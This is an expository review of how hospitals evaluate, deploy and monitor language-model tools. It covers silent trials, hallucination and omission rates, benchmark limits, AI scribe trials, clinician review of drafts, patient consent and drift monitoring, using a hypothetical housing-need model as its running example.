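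In Hatef and colleagues' study, precision ranged from 0.45 to 1.0 across the three health systems and sensitivity from 0.68 to 0.96. They describe the software as generally valid, which seems generous because more than half of its positive results at one site were wrong. The variation can't be attributed only to moving the software between sites, because each site adapted the rules to its own notes, and two sites compared the output with patients' questionnaire answers while the third used chart review. Notes and patients' answers can disagree, as they did in the SODA study, so the two sites that used questionnaires probably had the harder test.

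A hospital that acquires a housing model from elsewhere should first run it unchanged on its own notes to measure how much the model's performance drops. The hospital can then adapt the model using some patients' notes and test it again on notes from other patients.

### Silent trials

Before anyone relies on a model, a silent trial would expose whether it depends on notes that are written too late to be useful. Archived records are complete, but on a ward the discharge summary that names a patient's shelter may not exist until the patient is leaving, when it is too late to call a social worker. A model that relied on discharge summaries would pass all three tests on old records and fail in use.

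Gallifant and colleagues silently ran their system for detecting the side effects of cancer immunotherapy on 884 new notes over three months. On old notes, its F1 score for detecting current side effects had been 0.92. On the new notes, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The new scores also cover how well the system recorded the cause of a side effect and the doctor's certainty about it, so they aren't directly comparable with the old one. But the score for identifying the cause fell from at least 0.92 to 0.77.

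Gallifant and colleagues attributed the decline to new record templates, a wider range of cases and differences in how clinicians write. They had also refined their prompts on just 26 notes, all from patients with the same side effect. They concluded that a hospital can't validate such a system once and leave it alone.

Performance doesn't always fall on live data. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, tested software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It scores each patient's risk from measurements and uses a language model to read the notes when the score is uncertain. On old records, it found 72.1% of cases, and 52.9% of its alarms were correct. On 754 new emergency visits, it found 70.8% of cases, and 58.2% of its alarms were correct. The old records were less than a year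 older than the new ones, so hospital practice had had little time to change. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alarm went off, so many of the false alarms might still have been useful.

A silent trial can be too small to detect a serious problem. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* (Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues, 2023) describes a silent test at the University of Wisconsin of a tool that reads notes for signs of opioid misuse. On 100 hospital stays, the tool had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 92%, which the team considered similar to earlier results.

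However, specificity was 99% in the earlier validation, where the tool raised about six false alerts per 1,000 patients. If about 2% of patients misuse opioids, as the earlier figures imply, a specificity of 92% would mean nearly 80 false alerts per 1,000. The sample isn't enough to determine which specificity figure is more accurate. Its margin of error suggests that it included only about 14 patients with opioid misuse, so it wasn't a typical group of patients either.

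Before the launch, the Wisconsin team also interviewed five people about the planned alert. As a result, the team excluded certain patients, let clinicians decline the recommendation and produced a leaflet explaining the tool. It could not have identified the need for any of these changes from a score. Cybersecurity approvals caused the longest delay in building the system, because patients' information had to pass between two companies' cloud services.

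The clearest example of a silent trial that led to a repair comes from imaging. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing, when the team ran it on new patients. The team found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent trial data. The team also learned that patients didn't understand how the model would be used in their care, and accounted for this in the final design.

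*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical scores, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what was true of the patients on site. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines exist for these trials. The review team is writing some and wants silent trials to become mandatory.

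The hospital can size its trial using the rule that a validation study needs at least 100 people who have the outcome. If 20% of patients have a housing need, the trial needs about 500 patients. If 2% do, it needs about 5,000, and staff must find out whether each of them, or at least a large random sample, has a need. The hospital should also decide in advance what to do when a reviewer discovers that a patient is about to be discharged in January to live in a car. Withholding the model's output protects the experiment, but the hospital can't ignore a danger that its staff have seen.

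### Counting what a generator adds and leaves out

A discharge summary can contain false claims and also leave out the most important fact. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues, 2025) proposes classifying the errors in generated text, comparing versions of the software as developers change it, and assessing the harm the errors could do. All seven authors list an affiliation with Tortus AI, a London company that makes software for writing up consultations. The approach is sensible, but the company has an interest in how such errors are counted and graded, so a hospital should have people from outside the company repeat the measurements.

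To find hallucinations, reviewers generally break the summary into separate claims and look for each one in the record. To find omissions, they start with the record, list what the summary should contain and check whether it is there. Finding omissions takes more judgement, because clinicians may disagree about what belongs on the list.

Reviewers then grade each error by what could happen if nobody noticed it. Suppose a summary gives the wrong admission date, lists the patient as living with a sister who has died, and omits that he has nowhere to keep his insulin cold. The first error is minor. The second could lead staff to send him home with nobody to help him, and the third could put him back in hospital. A plain error count would treat all three the same. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, rated outputs on a three-point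 scale from not harmful to highly harmful.

Counting both hallucinations and omissions is useful because a developer can reduce hallucinations by making the software write less, but this tends to increase omissions. In that study, using several language models together instead of one reduced hallucinations from 33.6% to 20.6% and omissions from 38.5% to 24.5%. Those rates are still high for advice on emergency treatment.

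Hallucination rates are hard to compare between studies. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites reported rates from 1.47% to 61.6% for medical summaries. Some of that range could come from what researchers count. If each summary has 20 claims, 2% of claims are false, and the errors are independent, about 33% of summaries will contain at least one false claim, so a vendor could truthfully report either rate.

An average error rate doesn't show which facts the software gets wrong. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, models summarising reports of operations to remove clots after a stroke had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. Nearly 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side for the blood vessel. The team could check for that error automatically by comparing the side named in the summary with the side in the report.

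Doctors make mistakes too, so a fair test compares generated summaries with ones doctors wrote. In the 2024 paper *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers rated the software's notes below physicians' for patient safety (4.06 against 4.50 out of 5). In the 2026 paper *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers who didn't know who or what had written each summary preferred the software's one-line summaries to physicians' for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. One line is an easier task than a full handoff note, so comparing the two studies gives only a rough measure of progress. The newer study also used old records, and its authors want a test in live emergency departments next.

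Many studies don't measure these errors. Only two of the 11 studies reviewed in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* counted hallucinations or errors. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries. Two of those studies had external validation, and one analysed risks to patients.

### What a benchmark score can predict

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, which developers use to compare models. It is an easy way to rule out weak ones. But a model's training data may have included the questions, a problem known as contamination, and its score then partly measures memory. Training on the notes the questions are based on can cause the same problem. Me-LLaMA, the medical model that reproduced passages from MIMIC-III, would have an unfair advantage on a benchmark built from those notes.

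Developers can reduce contamination by restricting access to a benchmark or by replacing its questions. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes software that writes new questions and answers from patients' notes, so that a hospital can keep its test up to date. Nineteen physicians checked the software once. Checking it only once saves a great deal of work, but the software may make mistakes on later notes, so somebody should keep checking a sample of its questions and answers.

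Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but clinicians don't ask questions that way. Kim and colleagues tested 24 models with series of linked questions about discharge summaries. The models were worse at identifying which part of the record supported an answer than at giving the answer. Doing well on single questions didn't reliably predict how well they handled a series, because early mistakes led to later ones. The team partly built this effect into the test by writing wrong answers that followed from earlier wrong answers. Real conversations can go wrong in the same way, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often.

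Because physicians are expensive, many teams use another language model as a judge to grade free-text answers. *CardioBench* (2026), a test of heart care, warns that such judges may overvalue answers that are long or merely sound plausible. Its other method, counting the key points an answer includes, is easier to check but can miss a correct point that is worded differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that most evidence about judges comes from old cases and benchmarks, and that a judge that works at one hospital may not work at another.

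Teams usually validate a judge by comparing its grades with physicians' grades, so they need to know how often physicians agree with each other. This varies with the question. The two clinicians who reviewed the false sepsis alarms agreed on 49 of the 50, but they were answering yes or no. Gallifant and colleagues' research staff agreed far less when they graded the severity of side effects without help. If two physicians give the same grade 75% of the time, a judge that matches either of them 75% of the time does about as well as another physician. The hospital can also test whether a judge favors longer answers by adding harmless sentences to a few answers and seeing whether their grades go up.

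Models' diagnostic scores in late 2026 are high, but they depend heavily on how much of the work has already been done for the model. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (October 2026), ten models reached the right diagnosis in 91.0% of cases when they had the complete case, but in 74.2% when they worked prospectively, without a completed diagnosis to guide the choice of evidence. When the completed diagnosis did guide that choice, accuracy was 86.5%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from deciding what evidence to look for, a difficulty that a benchmark of neatly written cases would miss altogether. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory, since each model had at most 92 usable cases.

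Better benchmarks can close some of this gap, for instance by including vague questions and incomplete records. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that they can't close all of it. A benchmark measures a proxy for benefit to patients, and no set of questions can show that the proxy and the benefit are correlated. Even a perfect score for the housing model wouldn't show whether its flags help anyone find housing.

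### What published evaluations leave out

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 evaluations of language models and sorted what each measured into categories such as accuracy, fairness and privacy. Accuracy was the most common, at 57.9%. Two studies (0.8%) measured privacy protection, and none measured security.

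These percentages depend on how the team sorted the studies. It used keywords, with help from a language model, and checked the results for consistency automatically instead of having people label the studies again. The keywords for fairness and inclusiveness, a category that 37.7% of studies addressed, included "concise" and "comprehensive", so a study that rated how concise a chatbot's answers were could count as a study of fairness. The share that tested fairness between groups is probably much lower.

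The figures for privacy and security are so low that better sorting would probably not change the conclusion for these studies. But the review included only studies with a numerical result, and it searched for titles about evaluation, so it may have missed specialised work on whether models reveal training data. Matsuoka and colleagues rightly describe a gap in reporting, and they did not find that the models themselves had poor privacy or security.

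Their search ended in January 2025. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) searched up to April 2026 and included 78 studies. A third described how they handled privacy or data. That figure may overstate the improvement on 0.8%, because a study can meet the standard by saying that it kept its data on a secure server, without testing whether the model reveals any of it. Nine of the 78 took place in real clinical care, and six were controlled trials. The other 69 used benchmarks, old records or simulated work.

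The two reviews chose their studies differently, so they can't show whether practice improved between 2025 and 2026.

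## What happens when clinicians and patients use these systems?

Once the hospital switches on its housing model, the model's effect depends on what social workers do with its flags. Guidelines therefore recommend limiting what a system is used for, having a person review its output, explaining that output, training staff and telling patients about it. Researchers have rarely tested these safeguards one at a time. The strongest trials compare care with and without a whole system, usually one that drafts notes or warns clinicians about possible mistakes.

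### Do AI scribes save time?

An AI scribe records an appointment and drafts a note for the clinician to correct and sign. In a simulation described in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, scribes cut documentation time by 69.1%. Trials with real patients have found much smaller savings.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to write notes as usual. Nabla reduced time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual care. The reduction with DAX was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If all of Nabla's time savings came from those visits, it cut note-writing time in them by about a third, though doctors may have chosen visits where they expected it to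 help.

In a Wisconsin trial, 66 clinicians started using an AI scribe in three waves over 24 weeks, in random order. Afshar and Baumann (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that, with extreme values excluded, time on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. The fall in work outside working hours was no longer statistically significant after a similar correction.

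The clearest benefit was to the clinicians' well-being. On a five-point scale of exhaustion and detachment from work, scores fell by 0.44, according to the summary in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. Professional fulfilment did not improve significantly. The clinicians had volunteered and knew when they had the scribe, so some of the improvement may reflect their expectations.

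A much larger, non-randomised study from 2026 also found modest time savings. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) reports that it covered 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, 21% of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters saw about half an extra patient a week. Rotenstein (2026), the lead researcher, reports no significant change in the time adopters spent on records outside working hours. Her colleague Rebecca Mishuris, quoted by Mass General Brigham, thinks the time saved is too small to fully explain the drop in burnout that other studies have found.

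Clinicians tend to overestimate how much time these systems save them. Doctors in Stanford's pilot of drafted discharge summaries thought they saved more than ten minutes per summary, but the saving measured from computer logs was three minutes at best. The researchers suggest that correcting a draft felt like less effort than writing from scratch. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes according to logs, while most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic. Hospitals should therefore use logs to measure time saved and ask clinicians about exhaustion separately, because a tool can make work less tiring without making it much shorter.

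The largest drops in burnout come from studies without a comparison group. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days, but the pilot with the 13.6-minute saving found no significant change. A meta-analysis from August 2026, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence that scribes save time as low certainty. Its burnout estimates are consistent with no benefit in some settings.

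### Are the notes any good?

Doctors in the 238-person trial reported that both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant mistakes. In a study led by the US Veterans Health Administration, researchers gave recordings of five simulated primary-care visits to 11 AI scribes and to human clinicians, then asked raters to score the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness (UW Medicine, 2026). For one visit, they scored 23 points lower than the clinicians on a 50-point scale (epocrates, *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care*, 2026).

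That comparison put the scribes at a disadvantage. NEJM Clinician points out that some of the recordings were hard to follow: two had speakers with accents, one was noisy, and in one both people wore masks. Raters also scored the scribes' drafts before any clinician had corrected them, and the people writing from recordings probably had more time than a busy doctor would. But patients have accents and clinics are noisy, so a hospital should include such visits in its own tests.

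The Wisconsin team got a better result, with an average accuracy of 4.44 out of 5 across 7,966 notes. The two results aren't comparable, though, because the team had planned to have a language model do this scoring. Separately, professional coders found that billed diagnoses matched the documentation better when clinicians had used the scribe (6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94). That helps the hospital get paid correctly, but it doesn't show that patients got better care.

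AI scribes may also shift work from the clinician who writes a note to the people who read it. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study in which scribe users spent slightly less time writing but produced longer notes. If a scribe saves one doctor two minutes but three later readers each spend an extra minute on the note, the hospital loses a minute overall. Studies that record only the writer's time would miss this loss.

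### Fewer errors, but not clearly healthier patients

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the record as a clinician fills it in. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers optional advice. A red warning opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

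*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. When Penda, the clinic operator, phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

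Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, employed the researchers. The reviewers also judged care from clinicians' notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. If a clinician asked about allergies but recorded the answer only after a prompt, the tool would seem to have prevented an error in care when it had only improved the note.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

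Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, for example, 90 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it.

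The trial therefore rules out a large effect on short-term health, but not a small benefit. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so even an excellent tool could have prevented few failures. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

Clinicians with the tool wrote better records. In a review of 2,000 visits, they had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan. But they were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever, and not clearly better at diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition. Average spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model, though the four cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

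This is some of the best evidence available on a language model in routine care, but the model is already old. A newer one might give better advice, but the advice would still have to change what clinicians do. AI Consult's advice often didn't, even when it was good.

### Keeping a system to its intended use

A statement of intended use specifies who should use a system, for which patients and for what decision. For the housing model, it might be "to help ward social workers decide whom to visit before discharge". If the hospital then wanted to use the flags to estimate how long patients will occupy a bed, it would have to evaluate that use first.

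Clinicians may use a tool for different patients than its buyers had in mind. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a US emergency department where doctors used an ambient scribe in 11.2% of eligible visits, mostly for less serious cases and patients who didn't need an interpreter. A tenth of the users accounted for 70.5% of those visits. The scribe was linked to 28% less documentation time during shifts, but this is weak evidence of what it would do for a critically ill patient who needs an interpreter.

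Chelsea and Westminster, an NHS trust in London, has used software to draft discharge letters since August 2025, and the NHS plans to offer it nationally. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners want more evidence of safety before that happens (Digital Health, *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool*, 2026). *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes keen use of a similar tool at a Dutch hospital, but popularity isn't evidence of safety, because clinicians may like a draft that contains mistakes they haven't noticed.

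The trials don't compare a narrow intended use with a broad one, so the case for this safeguard rests mainly on the reasoning that validation covers only the uses somebody tested. A hospital can enforce the limit by restricting access, for example by letting only social workers see the housing flags so that a bed manager can't use them.

### Can a reviewer catch the mistakes?

Nearly every hospital that uses generated text says that a clinician checks it. The danger is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

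In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary-care doctors to answer simulated patient messages using AI-written drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the flawed draft without changing it.

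Twenty doctors is a small sample, and doctors may take more care with real patients. On the other hand, a simulation with four bad drafts gives reviewers plenty to find, while errors in practice may be rare enough that reviewers stop looking. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 20 dangerous errors and reviewers miss two-thirds of them. Review would stop about seven errors and let about 13 reach patients, so it is useful but falls far short of guaranteeing safety.

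Knowing about AI may not be enough to protect clinicians from its errors. Sucharitrak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, cites a randomised trial in which a language model's wrong suggestions impaired diagnostic reasoning even among clinicians who were well versed in AI. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026) examined health professionals who use generative AI for documentation. Users estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day, but their documentation burden was no lower than that of similar non-users. The study suggests that checking and editing absorb part of the time saved, which is a likely reason why checks are incomplete.

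Thorough review of software-drafted notes is hard to sustain when it takes more time than the draft saves. If a drafted discharge summary saves three minutes but tracing every claim back to the record takes five, a careful doctor would finish sooner without the draft. In that case, a hospital that buys the software to save time is relying on doctors not to check everything.

Reviewers can also reject good advice. In the Kenyan trial, experts examined 1,000 red warnings and rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the warnings fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The experts thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Some clinicians may have known something that wasn't in the record, for example that the patient couldn't pay for a test, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the decisions.

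Whether review adds safety depends largely on what the reviewer can compare the output with.

| Output | What the reviewer can check it against | What the reviewer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe's note | Their own memory of the appointment | A missing detail, especially if they sign the note hours later |
| Reply to a patient's message | The patient's record, if they open it | Sensible-sounding advice that doesn't suit this patient |
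| Summary of a long hospital stay | Weeks of notes by other people | An event from before they met the patient |
| Housing flag | A conversation with the patient | A patient who has no flag |

The third row is the most worrying. Liang, a doctor quoted by Stanford, found the drafted summaries especially helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. A draft saves the most reading for these patients, but a doctor is also least able to correct their summaries from memory. Independent reviewers found no severe harm in that pilot, but it was small and short enough that rare harm could easily have gone unseen.

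The housing model is easier to review because a social worker can ask the patient. This corrects false alarms but doesn't help patients the model missed, so the hospital should make sure social workers keep looking for housing problems themselves.

### Making review work better

One remedy is to force people to look at a warning. Penda's first version of AI Consult gave advice only when clinicians asked for it, which they did in about 60% of visits. The second version ran automatically, and clinicians had to acknowledge a red warning before dismissing it. This ensured that the advice appeared on the screen, but the response to the 1,000 warnings suggests that people can click "acknowledge" without thinking.

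Forced warnings also have to be rare. During testing, AI Consult raised too many red warnings about incomplete patient histories. The warnings were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required impractically large changes to how clinicians documented visits. Penda relaxed the threshold for histories but kept it strict for missing vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure.

Timing mattered as well. Penda first ran the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The team moved the check to when a clinician finishes a section of the record. The housing flag also needs to appear early, because it is of little use once the patient has packed to leave.

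Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the model's answer. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes how a German hospital did this with 17 head and neck cancer patients. A panel of specialists agreed on a recommendation, then read advice from two small language models running on a laptop. The ethics committee required this order so that the models wouldn't steer the decision. The panel changed its recommendation once, after reading in a model's advice about a scan finding that nobody had followed up.

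The panel members flagged potentially hazardous content in 27% of their ratings of one model and 17% of their ratings of the other, so it probably helped that they had made their decisions before seeing the models' advice. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much the order helped. Deciding first also saves no time, so it is practical for a few high-stakes decisions but not for a hundred messages a day.

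Developers also propose linking each claim to its source passage or highlighting claims with low model confidence scores. Links should make checking quicker, but they can't show what the draft left out. Highlighting helps only if confidence scores tend to be lower for false claims. Otherwise, a reviewer may trust a false claim because it isn't highlighted.

A hospital can test any of these designs much as Biro and colleagues tested the review of drafts, by planting errors, including omissions, in practice drafts and counting how many of them staff catch with and without the new feature. It should also include correct drafts and count how often staff make them worse.

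### Explanations that clinicians like

In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians to design explanations for a system that uses interview transcripts to predict who is at risk of psychosis. The standard explanation is a chart of the words that most influenced the prediction. The new formats included a chart of symptoms, a key sentence and a short narrative with a quotation from the patient.

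Twenty-eight clinical experts rated how easy each format was to interpret. The word chart scored 2.18 out of 5, the symptom chart with a narrative scored 4.32, and a single key sentence scored 4.25. This is good evidence that clinicians should help design explanations, because the experts rated the format that developers use by default lowest.

The experts weren't asked to make decisions, so this isn't evidence that explanations improve them. A second language model wrote the narratives, so a clear narrative could still misdescribe why the first model made its prediction. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer might make a reviewer more likely to accept that answer, so any test of explanations should include cases where the system is wrong.

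For the housing model, I'd show an exact quotation from the note, with its date and author, because that is the plainest option. A social worker who sees "staying in shelter" beside a date from three years ago can tell that the model probably relied on outdated information.

### What training changes

Training can change how people use a system, though not always for long. In a pilot of note-writing software at KidsAbility, the Ontario children's centre, DiMaio and colleagues found that the software saved time only when therapists gave it very brief notes to expand. Coaching persuaded them to write briefly, but they tended to return to detailed notes afterwards. The finished notes scored higher than manually written ones for clarity and completeness, so the therapists were using the software to improve quality rather than save time, which may have been sensible.

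Penda's experience was better, and the tool's effect grew after managers began actively encouraging clinicians to use it. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, but it could also mean that clinicians had learned what to type to avoid a warning, which would help patients less.

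Long-term use might instead weaken skills. Sucharitrak cites research in which doctors became worse at finding growths during colonoscopies after they lost AI assistance. The same may not happen with text, but the hospital could check by having social workers occasionally assess patients without seeing the flags.

Training that only warns staff that "AI can make mistakes" seems unlikely to achieve much. If staff reviewed drafts with planted errors and then saw what they had missed, they would at least practice the task. The hospital could also measure how many errors they catch and repeat the measurement six months later.

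### Telling patients and asking to record them

A patient who knows that software wrote part of a note has a reason to read it carefully and report mistakes. Telling patients also respects those who would rather not have software involved. A poster in the waiting room probably serves neither purpose very well.

Trials of clinical tools provide little evidence about the effect of telling patients that a tool was used. In the Kenyan trial, patients consented to take part but never saw AI Consult on the screen. Their satisfaction was the same with and without it, and consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups. These results suggest that the tool didn't disrupt appointments, but they don't show how patients would react if a clinician told them that software had questioned the diagnosis.

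Scribes require consent as well as disclosure, because they record a private conversation. Afshar and Baumann report that 99.92% of patients in the Wisconsin trial consented and 22 declined, which implies roughly 27,500 requests. Consultant360 reports that clinicians wrote 71,487 notes during the trial, 38% of them (about 27,200) with the scribe. The consent rate therefore seems to cover only visits in which the clinician had chosen to use the scribe, and clinicians may not have asked patients they expected to refuse.

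The rate is also far above the 55.3% found elsewhere after a fuller explanation. Patients may find it hard to say no to their own doctor at the start of an appointment, especially after only a one-sentence explanation. A hospital could send the explanation beforehand, let patients refuse at the front desk, and record how many patients were never asked.

Patients interviewed in Wisconsin described clinicians as more attentive and notes as easier to read with the technology. But the team interviewed only 20 of the 856 people it invited, and those 20 were probably more comfortable with the technology than most.

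Permission to record for the note shouldn't count as permission for the vendor to keep the recording and use it to improve its products, which is the issue in the lawsuit against the children's hospital in Ohio. Other people may also be in the room. KidsAbility's therapists often work in classrooms full of other children, where recording isn't possible. That was one reason the centre chose software that works from a therapist's own rough notes, which avoids the consent problem.

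### When patients ask a chatbot themselves

Patients who use a chatbot at home have no clinician to review its answers. They also have to decide what to tell it, which is a serious weakness.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, including GPT-4o, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full descriptions directly. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the comparison group. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

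The models had the knowledge people needed, but it got lost in conversation because people left out important details and didn't always pick the right option when a model offered several possibilities. Software that simulated patients didn't reproduce these failures, so a developer who tested only with it would have missed them.

The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it less. The models are also several generations old. Current ones have more medical knowledge, but the old ones already identified the conditions about 95% of the time, so a lack of medical knowledge wasn't what held people back. A chatbot that asks better questions could help much more. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with people, including those who read slowly or are using their second language.

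The hospital would face the same difficulty if it turned its housing model into a chatbot for patients. A man who sleeps on his cousin's sofa may type that he has somewhere to stay. A social worker would ask how long he can stay there, and the hospital would have to build that question into the chatbot.

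## Can a hospital tell when a deployed system goes wrong?

Suppose the housing model finds 90% of patients with a need in its first month but only 70% a year later. The social workers would still get a list of flagged patients every morning, and the list would look much the same, because the patients the model now misses don't appear on it.

### Why performance changes after launch

Performance can drift even if nobody modifies the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists several causes, including changes in patients, clinical practice, coding systems and data from other software.

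A new template could be enough to cause errors in the housing model. If the admission form starts printing "Housing: stable / unstable / unknown" in every note, the model may react to the word "unstable" in the notes of people who own their homes. The model could also make errors on new groups of patients. For example, the hospital might take over a clinic for farm workers who live in trailers owned by their employers, a situation missing from the training notes. Or the social workers might start writing up their visits in a separate app, so that the most informative notes no longer reach the model.

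Other AI tools can change the notes too. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 73% of US hospitals used software to draft notes from appointments in 2025. These AI scribes can make notes longer and may word things differently from a doctor in a hurry. A hospital that buys one changes the input to every other system that reads its notes, so it should retest those systems.

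A vendor's unannounced change of model may be the hardest problem to notice. The product keeps its name and screens, but the hospital's prompt goes to a different model and may get different answers. Hospitals can avoid this by running a model themselves. Yuksel (2025) describes a European university hospital that installed an open language model, Qwen3-235B, on its own premises and connected it to its record system. A vendor cannot replace that model without the hospital's knowledge, but the hospital has to manage its own upgrades.

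### The monitoring loop

Guidance from several medical specialties recommends much the same routine of keeping a log, reviewing a sample of outputs, comparing groups of patients, setting limits in advance and deciding who acts when the system exceeds them.

A hospital first needs a log, because nobody can investigate an error without knowing what the system received and produced. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording which system and version was used, along with the relevant input and output, so that staff can reconstruct what happened. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* adds that the hospital should keep its own record of which version is running, even when a vendor supplies the updates.

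Scout, a system that searches and summarises patients' records, shows how a good log can help a hospital find faults. Clinicians can save a task for reuse, and Scout logs each use with the response, the citations, the cost and any feedback. According to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), staff could use this log to sample the outputs, retest tasks after a model changed and find out who had used a faulty task. Clinicians had run 752 saved tasks a total of 15,322 times, but only two of the tasks had completed the central review for use across the whole organisation. The hospital can still use the log to monitor the other 750. The study followed Scout for only 29 days after it opened to everyone, so it can't show whether staff keep checking over the longer term.

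A log is also another store of patients' information, so the hospital has to protect it as carefully as the notes and decide when to delete it.

Staff should then compare errors between groups, as in validation. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may stay accurate overall while getting worse for one hospital or patient group. Suppose the housing model finds 90% of the patients with a housing need in every group at launch, but later finds only half of those who need an interpreter. If patients who need an interpreter make up a tenth of everyone with a housing need, the model's overall sensitivity falls only from 90% to 86%.

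The cardiology framework suggests several triggers for a reassessment, such as poorer calibration, an unacceptable gap between groups, more false alarms or a clinically important missed case. It leaves the hospital to decide what counts as unacceptable. The hospital should set these thresholds before launch, since people can usually explain away a disappointing figure once they have seen it. For some errors, such as a summary containing another patient's history, one case is enough to start an investigation.

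Finally, somebody needs the power to stop the system. *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* recommends that oversight rules include the authority to pause or modify it. In a 2024 American Hospital Association survey, 74% of hospitals that used predictive AI (software that classifies patients or scores their risk) said that several people or groups were accountable for evaluating it, according to ONC, the US government's health IT office. About a quarter named four. Sharing the work makes sense, but one named person should be able to switch off the housing model at any hour without calling a meeting.

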